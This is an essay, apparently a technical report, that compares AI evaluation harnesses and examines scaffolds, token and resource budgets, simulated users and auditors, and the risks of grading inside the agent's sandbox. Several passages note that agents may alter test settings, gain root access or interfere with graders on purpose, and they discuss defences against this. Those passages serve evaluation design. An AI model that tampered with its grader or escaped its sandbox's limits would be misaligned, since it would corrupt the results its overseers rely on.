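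NVIDIA lists no command for regrading stored responses. A programmer could probably regrade them by calling `verify()` with the response and expected answer from each record. This wouldn't work for the SWE-bench example, because NVIDIA keeps the agent's sandbox only until `verify()` has finished.

lm-evaluation-harness saves work products only when the user asks for them. According to EleutherAI's *CLI Reference*, the option `--log_samples` saves the model's inputs and outputs, and `--predict_only` saves them without computing any metrics. The second option resembles Inspect's `--no-score`, but the reference lists no counterpart to `inspect score`. It lists three commands, which run evaluations, list tasks and validate tasks. Another option stores responses in a database, so a user who changes only a metric can presumably repeat the run with those responses instead of paying for new ones.

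The latest design of lm-evaluation-harness has clearer internal boundaries. In version 0.4, the `Task` object handled both the results for each item and their aggregation. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), released in May, belongs to that series. The documentation for version 0.5 describes a separate `Scorer`, which filters responses, scores them, combines repeats and then aggregates over items. According to EleutherAI's *lm_eval.scorers* reference, the `Scorer` keeps the scores for individual repeats in one type of record and the combined score for each item in another. If several processes share a run, each keeps the scores for its own repeats and shares only the combined scores.

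With Harbor, the work product is often the state of the container, such as an edited program or a configured server. The reward file records the grader's verdict on that state but doesn't preserve the state. A task author can use JSON instead of plain text for the reward file to record several observations about one trial.

### What decides the next task

Users of each harness normally decide in advance which tasks to run. NeMo Evaluator accepts either a range of problems or a maximum number, which it takes from the beginning of the dataset. By default, it solves up to 32 problems at once. lm-evaluation-harness accepts a limit or a list of item numbers. HELM shuffles the items and takes as many as the user requests.

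Harbor defines a dataset as a collection of tasks. A task can have several steps, each with its own instruction and tests. The tests give intermediate grades, but the task's author fixes the order of the steps in advance.

NeMo Evaluator does have a command, `nel gate`, that makes a decision based on results. It compares a new model's results with a baseline across several benchmarks, and it can find the comparison inconclusive. An adaptive test could respond by giving more tasks, but `nel gate` only works on finished runs.

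HELM is the exception among the four. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) added an adaptive mode to it, which they describe in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*. They first used the results of many models to estimate the difficulty of questions in 22 datasets. Stanford CRFM's guide, which has the same title as the paper, explains that in adaptive mode HELM picks the question whose difficulty is closest to its current estimate of the model's ability. The user supplies an initial ability and the maximum number of questions.

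This changes the order of work, because an adaptive run can't prepare all its requests before the model answers any of them, as an ordinary HELM run can. An adaptive run also needs weights of evidence, which neither Inspect's `Sample` nor a HELM item has a standard place for. Truong and colleagues published the difficulty estimates as a separate dataset, so they didn't have to alter the scenarios. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page, the framework entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, which makes further development of the adaptive mode less likely.

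In the table, "fused" means that the same component, or the same package, covers two processes.

| Harness | Activity selection | Presentation | Response processing | Summary scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Dataset and user's settings; optional sample source or early stopping | Solver, tools and sandbox | Scorer | Reducers and metrics |
| NeMo Evaluator | Evaluation loop, over a fixed range | `seed()` and solver | `verify()`, fused with `seed()` in the environment class | Metrics package |
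| lm-evaluation-harness | User's limit or list of items | Prompt template and model backend | `Scorer`; fused with presentation in the task file | Fused with response processing in the `Scorer` |
| HELM | Random subset of the scenario; optional adaptive mode | Adapter and executor | Metric | Fused with response processing in the metric; `helm-summarize` across runs |
| Harbor | User's choice of dataset | Instruction, environment and agent | `tests/test.sh`, fused with presentation in the task package | Outside the task package |

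## Where does the test end and the test-taker begin?

An AI agent is harder to separate from its test than a person is from an exam, because the model can act only through its scaffold. Inspect's solver can contain both the scaffold and code that clearly belongs to the test, so evaluators can't tell from the software whether the scaffold is part of presentation or part of the participant. They have to decide, and their decision changes what the score describes.

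### Two claims from one number

Let S(m, s, e) be the score of model m with scaffold s under the remaining conditions e, such as the time limit.

If the scaffold counts as presentation, the participant is the model m alone. The administrator uses the same scaffold s₀ and conditions e₀ for every model, and the score S(m, s₀, e₀) supports a claim about the model under standard conditions. When another model scores lower, the evaluator can attribute the difference to the models, though the ranking might not hold with a different scaffold.

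If the scaffold counts as part of the participant, the participant is the pair (m, s), and only e₀ has to stay the same. The score then supports a claim about this model with this scaffold. A higher score may come from a better model, a better scaffold, or a scaffold that happens to suit the model.

A single run is consistent with treating the scaffold either as part of the test's presentation or as part of the participant. The choice matters when someone improves the scaffold. If the scaffold is presentation, the test has become easier and every model has to retake it. If the scaffold belongs to the participant, the test is as hard as before, and the old scores still stand because the improved scaffold creates a new, more proficient participant.

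### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human players. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines an action as a move that affects the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the system don't count, so a scaffold can do any amount of work between moves without directly lowering the score.

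In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two programs between the model and the game. It calls these programs harnesses, although they differ mostly in scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. Those scores come from different reasoning settings, and the table compares the harnesses at each setting. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less, about $17,000 to $23,000 each, against $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness.

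| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The harnesses differ in what information stays available to the model. On the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version.

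At equal reasoning effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at "max" to about 80 at "low". The harness also changes how much reasoning effort matters. The spread between the best and worst effort settings is 45 points on the Standard harness and 3 on the Provider Adapter, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for the harness. ARC Prize's testing policy specifies one run per score, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be chance, but the gaps between the harnesses are too large and too consistent in direction to be chance.

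ARC Prize treats Standard results as the like-for-like comparison because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. That interface contains all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. Provider adapters use features that each company designed for its own models, so comparing two adapter scores means comparing two combinations of model and scaffold. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. It now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

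The labels are easily lost in reporting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an eightfold rise.

### The case for each reading

Holding the scaffold constant keeps its builder's intelligence out of the score. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize bars custom harnesses from its official leaderboard for this reason. It also describes a test, done with Duke University, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played through a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. A scaffold written for a known game can contain much of the solution, and the model shouldn't get credit for that part.

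The Duke result has little bearing on the Provider Adapter, however. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no strategy for any particular game, and Astra's results with them come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

A standard interface can suit some models much worse than others, which is the argument for letting the model bring its own scaffold. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness, as of July, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.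 OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, and the post recommends OpenAI's own API, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra found an effect in the same direction.

ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for all test-takers, human or AI, so that none has extra information or context. A human player remembers the plan behind the last move without having to write it down, so retained reasoning looks more like the participant's own memory than outside help. ARC Prize could reply that Astra can write down its plan, and that failing to do so is a real weakness.

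ARC Prize is stricter about tools. It also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a setup with a sandbox for running code. Astra wrote its own board parsers, search algorithms and, for longer games, small software libraries. The human testers had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is almost exactly the claim "this model with this scaffold".

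PRO-LONG complicates the boundary in another way, because Astra made some of its own tools. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a scaffold in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills, launches subagents and revises its own prompt while it plays. An administrator can standardise only the starting point of such a scaffold, because much of it is the participant's work by the end of a game.

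We can resolve most of these cases by asking who supplied each piece of the scaffold. Anything the administrator gives to every participant is presentation, and anything the developer or the model contributes belongs to the participant. Under this rule, the Standard harness is part of the test, while the Provider Adapter's memory features and Astra's maze solver belong to the participant.

Which score to use depends on the question. Someone tracking progress across models needs scores from standard conditions, since otherwise improvements in scaffolds would be mistaken for improvements in models. A company choosing a coding agent should use the score for the model and scaffold it will deploy together. Dangerous capabilities are the hardest to assess, because an attacker can choose the scaffold, and a score from a plain one is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

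### Token budgets as a condition of the test

Token budgets, time limits and machine resources are part of e, so they stay on the test's side of the boundary under either reading. Almond and colleagues store such things in the task/evidence composite as environment variables, with font size, tool availability and simulator settings as examples. Activity selection can issue the instruction to stop a participant, as in a time-out, but presentation has to enforce the limit while the participant works.

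Many evaluations cap how many tokens (the units of text a model reads or writes) an agent may use per task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the effects of these caps. It ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks with one scaffold built in Inspect. The agents had 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and could submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was right and five times without it.

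For every run, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its best score. They could then compute the average score at any lower budget by leaving out later successes. The table gives the gain from the typical published budget to the largest budget tested, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
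|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains on the software benchmarks depend on the table's baseline, which is the top of the range of typical budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, measures from 1 million to 10 million tokens instead and gives a gain of about 25% on software tasks. HealthBench is the clear exception, because every model stopped improving there within the usual 16,000 tokens.

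A low token cap lowers newer models' scores more than older models', which does more harm than lowering every score by the same amount. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. In one of its tests, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

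The token budget has a large effect on headline measures of AI progress. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks, measured by how long a human would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, that length is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year's models is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the apparent speed of AI progress depends partly on a setting of the test environment.

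The budget is also hard to separate from the scaffold. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. That many tokens can't fit in an agent's context window, so the scaffold used compaction, which condenses earlier context. AISI says it cannot tell precisely how much of the gain comes from the scaffold's design and how much from the model. The larger budget might have achieved far less with a scaffold that didn't retain earlier information.

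A larger token budget doesn't always improve a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly ran out of tokens on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, but whose success rate barely improved with a much larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, while the best score on a benchmark of defensive security work came from a comparatively cheap run. Running out of tokens is therefore weak evidence that the budget was too small. An evaluator has to check whether the success rate is still rising as the budget increases.

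*CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that evaluators should report scores at one fixed, disclosed budget. It objects that developers publish Cybench results that count the best of many attempts, or that use extended reasoning, without the details needed to reproduce them. Such results can't be compared with a single attempt on a fixed budget. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report the whole curve of score against budget. The two proposals are fairly compatible, since anyone with the curve can read off the score at a given budget. The main objection to the curve is cost. AISI put the average at only about $10 per run with a 50-million-token limit, but many tasks and repeats make the total expensive.

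Using a longer run to estimate how an agent would perform on a lower budget assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the lower limit. That assumption may not hold if the agent knows its budget and paces itself.

An evaluation can also have a spending limit, but the published limit isn't always the one applied. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but every Astra run cost more.

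### Time and memory

Machine resources have a measurable effect, even though they look less like part of a test. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Segato and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. Each task has a recommended amount of processor power and memory. The strictest setting guaranteed exactly that amount and killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The loosest setting had no cap on resources.

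Success was 6 percentage points higher without a resource cap than with a strictly enforced one. Raising the cap to about three times the recommended resources reduced container crashes, and infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks. Scores changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the agents that crashed were failing anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because agents were now solving tasks in ways that only work on a large machine.

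One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs very little memory. Which approach succeeds depends on the container's memory limit, so applying the same limit to every AI model can still favour one over another.

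The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that single-run scores on SWE-Bench-Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The memory effect is no bigger than this random variation, but averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove it, because the memory limit applies to every run.

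Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of resources for each task and a higher limit at which the container is killed, close enough together that scores at the two differ only by noise. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the configurations are known to match. In Inspect, according to AISI's *Sandboxing* guide, an author can already set processor and memory limits in the sandbox configuration, and can make them a parameter of the whole test or vary them by sample.

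For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose new settings, including a flat limit of eight hours per task. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers treat a change in the agent's resources like a change in the prompt, so everyone has to rerun the trials.

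### When another model presents the task

In some evaluations, a language model presents the task. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer, following private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent talks with this simulated user, follows a company policy, and changes records in a database. Code then checks the final database against the expected one. A successor, τ²-bench, also gives the simulated user tools, so the agent may have to talk a customer through changing the settings on a phone.

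Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, leaves more of the work to models. A researcher writes a short starting instruction, for example to find out whether a model will deceive its user. An auditor model then converses with the model under test, writing the system prompt and the user's messages and making up the results of tool calls. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A separate judge model grades the transcripts.

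Mapping both onto the four processes shows how much one component can take over.

| Process | Simulated user in τ-bench | Auditor in Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Activity selection | The evaluator picks the scenario; the simulated user helps decide when the conversation ends | The researcher picks the starting instruction; the auditor picks each later probe |
| Presentation | The simulated user writes the customer's messages; ordinary code runs the agent's tools | The auditor writes the messages and the tool results |
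| Response processing | Code checks the database; the simulated user also interprets each reply in order to answer it | A judge grades the transcript; the auditor also interprets each reply in order to choose a probe |
| Summary scoring | Code combines results over tasks | Code combines the judge's grades; the auditor also forms its own impression as it goes |

The simulated user mostly handles presentation. It interprets what the agent says only so that it can answer as the customer would, and its interpretation doesn't count towards the score. The auditor runs through a whole assessment cycle at every turn. It reads a reply, updates its idea of how the model behaves, decides what would be most revealing next, and presents it. Almond and colleagues give a similar example of an assessment, in which a teacher and a student discuss philosophy. In both cases the running estimate is an informal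 impression, unlike the statistical scoring record that guides an adaptive test.

The formal grading remains separate in both tools. A researcher who distrusts Petri's judge can have another one grade the same transcripts. But nobody can similarly replace the auditor's rule for choosing probes, because that rule exists only in the auditor's instructions and the model's interpretation of them.

A fixed script would put the presentation back under the administrator's control and give every participant the same words. But suppose a customer wants to exchange some shoes. One agent asks for the order number first, another asks for an email address, and a third asks whether the customer would accept a refund. A script that answers "order 4417" in its second message makes sense only to the first agent. The test would then measure whether an agent asks questions in the order the scriptwriter expected,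 and much less of what τ-bench is meant to test, which is whether the agent can find out what a customer needs. A script would be even worse for an audit, because when a model gives an evasive answer, the useful next message is a question about that answer, which nobody could have written in advance.

The drawback is that two participants with the same scenario no longer take quite the same test. A simulated user may forget a detail or give the wrong address, and the agent will then fail the database check because of the user's mistake. With an auditor, a low rate of bad behaviour may mean that the model is well behaved or that the auditor asked poor questions. The presenter's model, version and instructions are therefore environment variables, and are at least as important to report as the memory limit. Evaluators can keep them fixed and repeat each scenario to reduce the effect of chance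 in any single conversation.

Recording one good audit and replaying the auditor's messages to the next model doesn't provide the benefits of a script. Once the new model gives a different answer, the next recorded message may be a reply to an answer it never gave.

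## What happens when grading takes place in the agent's own sandbox?

A sandbox affects how an agent works, and often its grade as well, because many graders run inside the sandbox. A work product such as a ticked option is easy to pass from presentation to response processing. But when an agent repairs a program or configures a server, the work product is the state of a whole machine, which is awkward to move. Several harnesses therefore run the tests on the machine that presented the task, which makes that machine part of the grader.

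### Shared sandboxes in practice

NVIDIA lists running an agent benchmark's tests inside the sandbox that the agent modified among NeMo Evaluator's design principles. In NVIDIA's SWE-bench example, the grading code doesn't check whether the agent's patch applied before it runs the project's tests, and it gives full marks if the test command exits without an error. If the agent has already edited the project's files in place, the patch will probably fail to apply, but the tests will still run on the edited files, so the grade will reflect the state of the sandbox rather than the patch.

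Harbor also grades in the agent's sandbox by default. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, the harness copies the task's tests into the agent's environment and runs the test script there. The script is supposed to install whatever the tests need. When Meridian Labs runs a Harbor task from Inspect, it uses this script as the scorer.

Inspect lets the task's author decide whether grading uses the agent's sandbox. Tools, agents and scorers can all use a sample's sandbox, but their own code normally runs outside it. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect sends commands into the sandbox from outside. A scorer can compare a submitted flag with the target without using the sandbox, but one that runs tests there relies on whatever programs and files the agent left behind.

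### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench uses a much smaller work product, a patch, which is a text listing the lines to change. According to its *Evaluation Guide*, the user submits a file in which each line gives one problem's identifier, the model's name and the patch. The *Evaluation Harness Reference* lists the steps after submission.

1. The harness prepares a Docker image for the problem, built up in layers for the language, the project's dependencies and the problem itself.
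2. It applies the patch to the project's code.
3. It runs the project's tests.
4. It decides whether the patch resolves the issue.
5. It calculates the metrics and writes the reports.

SWE-bench's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same procedure, which starts with setting up a Docker environment. The container is fresh in that only the text of the patch reaches it from the agent's machine.

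Grading can therefore happen on another computer, long after the agent has finished. Users can also submit the reference patches alone to check that the grader accepts correct solutions. SWE-bench estimates that a 16-core machine grades the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite in about 30 minutes, or 15 if all the images are already on disk. Keeping every image takes about 2,000 GB of disk space, compared with about 100 GB at the default setting.

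The harness saves the patch, the test script and the tests' output, so a person can investigate a surprising grade. It also stores each result by run name and problem, so a user who re-scores a problem with a new patch but reuses the old run name gets the old grade.

A patch contains only changes to the project's files. An agent that got the tests to pass partly by installing a newer package would succeed in its own sandbox but fail when its patch was tested in a separate environment. That is reasonable for SWE-bench, since a repair that works only on the agent's machine hasn't repaired the project. But a patch can't capture the result of tasks that require changes outside those files.

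### Three consequences for one coding task

Suppose an agent has to fix a small web service that rejects 29 February as a date. Once the agent has finished, the tests run in its sandbox. They start the service on port 8000, send it some dates, and compare its replies with the right ones.

The agent's changes can affect the grader. While debugging, the agent might change the project's test settings to skip slow tests and not change them back. If the leap-year test is one of the slow ones and the grader uses the same settings, a wrong fix passes. A correct fix can also fail, for example if the agent upgrades a package that the tests use to a version they don't work with. Both are accidents, but an agent might also interfere on purpose, and UK AISI has been researching defences against misaligned models that attack their sandboxes.

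A correct fix can also fail because of the state in which the agent left the sandbox. Suppose the agent started the service in the background to try it out, then made its last edit to the code without restarting it. When the tests try to start the repaired version, port 8000 is taken, so their requests go to the old process, which still rejects 29 February. Or suppose the agent removed the test program while resolving a package conflict. The test command then ends with an error, and a grader like the one in NVIDIA's example records a zero, as it would for a wrong answer.

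Inspect lets a scorer recognise one kind of false failure. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, a timeout can include a reason, which shows whether the command ran past its deadline or the sandbox stopped responding. A scorer can count the first as a wrong answer and report the second as an error. This wouldn't help if a leftover process slowed the tests by using most of the processor, because the test command would still have run past its deadline. SWE-bench keeps a separate count of failures that probably came from the infrastructure, but it doesn't remove them from the total.

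The third consequence is that the agent's work usually can't be regraded with new tests after the run. Suppose that a week later, a user notices that the tests never checked the year 1900, which wasn't a leap year, and adds a test for it. With a stored patch, regrading would take minutes. But Inspect normally deletes the containers at the end of each sample, and its log doesn't hold their files. The `inspect score` command can still apply a scorer that reads the log, but not one that needs to run tests in the deleted container.

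To apply a new test, the user has to rerun the agent on the task. The rerun costs about as much as the first run, and the agent may well write a different solution, so the user can't tell whether a grade changed because of the new test or the new attempt.

Inspect's `--no-sandbox-cleanup` option keeps the containers so that a person can open a shell in one and debug the agent. They could also run the new test there by hand, but the containers use resources as long as they exist, and the first round of grading may already have changed them.

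### Four remedies and their costs

The main remedies solve different parts of the problem, and evaluators can combine them.

| Remedy | Stops the agent's changes affecting the grader | Removes leftover processes | Allows re-scoring later | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Only for the protected files | No | No | Little, but an agent with root access can override them |
| Exporting named files | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, if the harness keeps the files | The author has to list the files in advance |
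| Snapshot of the machine | No, since it preserves the changes | Only if it leaves out memory | Yes, for whatever it contains | Storage |
| Clean container for grading | Mostly, though the agent's own code may still run there | Yes | Only if someone keeps the files too | A second container, and often a second image, for each task |

File permissions are the easiest safeguard to add. Harbor can run the agent and the test script as different operating-system users, so that the agent can't edit files reserved for the grader. Inspect has enforced file permissions more strictly since version 0.3.286 (28 October 2026). In that release, the UK AI Security Institute stopped Docker sandboxes from reading files through a privileged route and made reads and writes respect a particular user's permissions.

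Permissions can't restrain an agent with root access, which some tasks grant because the agent needs it to install software. AISI warns that a capable model may gain root access in its container even if it starts without it. Permissions also don't stop the old process on port 8000.

In May, Harbor (2026) introduced a way to grade exported files in a clean container. The task author lists the files the grader needs. When the agent finishes, Harbor copies them out, stops the agent's container, starts a new one for the tests, and puts the files back at the same paths. This extends SWE-bench's procedure from patches to files of any kind.

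For the date service, the author would list only the source code, so the altered test settings and the old process would stay behind in the agent's sandbox. The author could also install the test program in the grader's image beforehand, instead of over the network at the end of every run, when the installation can fail. The grader can also have a different amount of memory from the agent.

However, the source code may need packages that the agent installed, and the new container won't have them. Harbor's *convert-separate-verifier*, a guide to moving Terminal-Bench 3 tasks to this arrangement, adds a sentence to the instructions telling the agent to list its packages in a file. The change to response processing therefore requires a change to presentation. An agent that repairs the code correctly but leaves a package off the list can fail, even though the same work would have passed in its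 own sandbox.

The guide doesn't allow the agent to supply an installation script in place of the list, because the script would run with the grader's privileges. That reduces the risk, but the tests still have to run the agent's program, so some of the agent's code runs beside the grader even in a clean container. The separation is more complete when the grader only has to read a file, such as a table of results.

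Authors also have to maintain two images. If both contain a copy of the same data, someone may update only one, and the guide warns that none of its other checks would catch this. Harbor also silently ignores an export list in the wrong part of the settings file, so the grader receives no files. The guide therefore requires a run with the reference solution after every conversion, since a correct solution that scores zero shows that something went wrong in the handover.

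Copying can also fail during an evaluation. According to Harbor's *Artifact Collection*, Harbor records the failure and carries on. In Prime Intellect's `verifiers` library, which can run Harbor tasks, the whole run fails if a command that prepares files for export fails, because otherwise the tests might grade an out-of-date state without anyone noticing. Failing the run seems the better rule for grading, because a missing file can look like a wrong answer.

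Prime Intellect limits exported files to 32 MiB per run by default, and recommends raising the limit for tasks that produce trained models or disk images. It holds the files in memory during grading and leaves them out of the saved record, so a clean container doesn't by itself make re-scoring possible. Harbor keeps the exported files with the other results of the run. Prime Intellect also lets users go back to grading in the agent's sandbox if they would rather pay for only one sandbox per task.

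A snapshot requires less foresight because it can save whole directories, so nobody has to predict which files a future grader will need. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes a version for Inspect that is meant to help long runs recover from crashes. At intervals, Inspect saves the conversation and the files in chosen directories, by default the sandbox user's home directory. If the agent has finished and only the scoring has to be repeated, Inspect restores the files to a new container and scores them there.

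That comes close to re-scoring, but UK AISI describes using it only to retry a failed sample. By default, Inspect deletes the snapshots when the evaluation succeeds. A user can keep them, but would probably have to write the code that restores them for a new scorer. The author also has to add any project stored outside the home directory to the list of directories in advance.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns users of its platform that storage grows with the number of samples and the number and size of snapshots. For 500 samples with five epochs each, one 2 GB snapshot per run would take 5 TB. Inspect saves some space by storing only what has changed since the previous snapshot of the same run.

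Inspect's snapshots don't include memory or running processes. Tensorlake, which rents out cloud sandboxes, offers one kind of snapshot that saves only files and another that also saves memory and processes. The second kind would be worse for the date service, because restoring it would bring back the old process on port 8000. Either kind would restore the altered test settings if they were among the saved files. Snapshots preserve evidence for later, but they don't protect the grader from what the agent did to the machine. Harbor's roadmap includes improved snapshots, but as an aid to debugging.

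For an ordinary coding task, exporting and saving the code and its package list, then grading in a clean container, solves most of the problem with modest overhead. Snapshots are more useful when nobody knows in advance which files matter.

### Tasks that resist export

The Terminal-Bench 3 guide, which accompanies an audit of 230 proposed tasks, sorts tasks by whether their tests need only files, code with its packages, or live state such as a running process. Tasks that need live state are the hardest to convert. Harbor still advises authors to grade in the agent's environment if the tests must inspect its services, installed tools or full workspace.

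Suppose the date service also writes to a database in its own container. Under the first version of Harbor's new arrangement, stopping the agent's environment also removed the database, so the tests had nothing to query. According to the guide, there was no clean workaround when the tests depended on what the agent had written to the database. A service that only provides fixed data was easier to handle, because the author could start a second copy beside the tests.

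Harbor has since added a partial solution for databases. It first stops the agent's container so that none of the agent's leftover processes can interfere while it collects the evidence. It then runs a command in the database's container that writes the contents to a file, and passes that file to the grader. The tests can check every row the agent wrote, but not how quickly the database responds or whether it copes with many users at once.

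Export is harder when the service runs inside the agent's own container, for instance when the task is to repair a mail server. The grader could start a new server from the agent's configuration files, but that would test whether the files can produce a working server rather than whether the agent got the original one working. An agent that fixed the live server by restarting a stuck process might fail this test even though it had completed the original task.

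The author could instead move the mail server to a separate container. This works if the agent can do the job through the server's network interface. It works less well if the job involves editing system files or attaching a debugger, because the agent then needs a shell on the machine that is supposed to be separate.

Live networks have the same problem on a larger scale. In a hacking exercise, the scorer may have to grade the agent's access to another machine, which depends on open connections and running programs on both machines. Inspect lets an author name the containers, for example `default` for the agent's machine and `victim` for the target. A scorer can then send its commands to the victim, so it doesn't have to rely on programs that the agent installed on its own machine. But an agent that succeeds may control the victim, so the evidence there isn't fully independent of the agent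 either.

The guide suggests another approach for tasks whose live services are split between the agent's container and separate ones. The task takes all its measurements while the system is still running, and the clean container reads only the stored results. This splits response processing into live measurement and later judgment.

How much a user can regrade then depends on what the live part records. If it records only "passed" for the mail server, nobody can later apply a different pass mark. If it stores every test message with the server's reply and the time it took, another grader can apply a stricter rule to the same evidence, although it can't send new test messages.

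## Where do harnesses run together grading a response and computing the final score?

HELM grades responses and computes the final score in the same metric class, and lm-evaluation-harness does both in its `Scorer`. Inspect has separate components, but a choice about grading still often determines part of the final calculation, sometimes without the evaluation's author noticing.

### Metrics attached to the scorer

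Someone writing a scorer in Inspect normally declares its metrics on the line directly above the scorer's code. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's `close_enough()` takes the last number in a response and accepts it if it is within 1% of the target. The line above it, `@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])`, makes Inspect report the share of correct answers and its standard error. The grading rule does not require those two metrics.

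When a task overrides a scorer's metrics, its list replaces the scorer's list completely, so an author who adds one metric must list accuracy and the standard error again to keep them. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect's headline figure is by default the first metric of the first score, so if a scorer lists the standard error before accuracy, the standard error becomes the headline figure. A task author can avoid this by naming the headline metric.

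A scorer and a metric depend on each other more closely when the scorer returns several values. The UK AI Security Institute's *Multiple Scorers* includes a scorer that counts the letters a and e in a response, and a metric that adds up both counts over all samples. The metric reads the counts by the names `a_count` and `e_count`, so it stops working if someone substitutes a scorer that counts the same letters under other names.

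### How labels become numbers

Inspect's built-in scorers for right-or-wrong questions label each response correct, incorrect, partial or no answer. The default conversion function turns these labels into 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. Giving half credit for a partly correct answer is a summary scoring decision, but the function applies it before any metric runs.

The default reducer, the mean, runs before the accuracy metric, even when there is only one epoch. Suppose a scorer returns "pass" or "fail" instead of the standard labels. The reducer's default converter turns "pass" into 0, so a model that passes every sample gets an accuracy of zero. Giving the accuracy metric a converter that maps "pass" to 1 doesn't help, because the reducer has already replaced the label with 0. The evaluation's author has to give the reducer the same converter.

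The label for "no answer" disappears at the same point. A scorer can use it to distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer, but the default reducer turns both labels into 0, and most metrics receive only the zeros. The log still has the original labels for each epoch. The `frequency()` metric, which counts how often each label occurs, can use them because it receives the scores before reduction.

Reducers also keep only the first epoch's metadata for a score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* therefore advises against storing values in metadata for a metric to average. If a scorer stored an agent's step count in metadata and the user ran five epochs, the metric would average only the step counts from the first epoch.

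### Several scores from the same observations

Suppose a model attempts three samples four times each. It succeeds four times on sample A, twice on B and never on C. Six of Inspect's twelve observations are then correct, and the final accuracy depends on the reducer.

| Reducer | A | B | C | Accuracy | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
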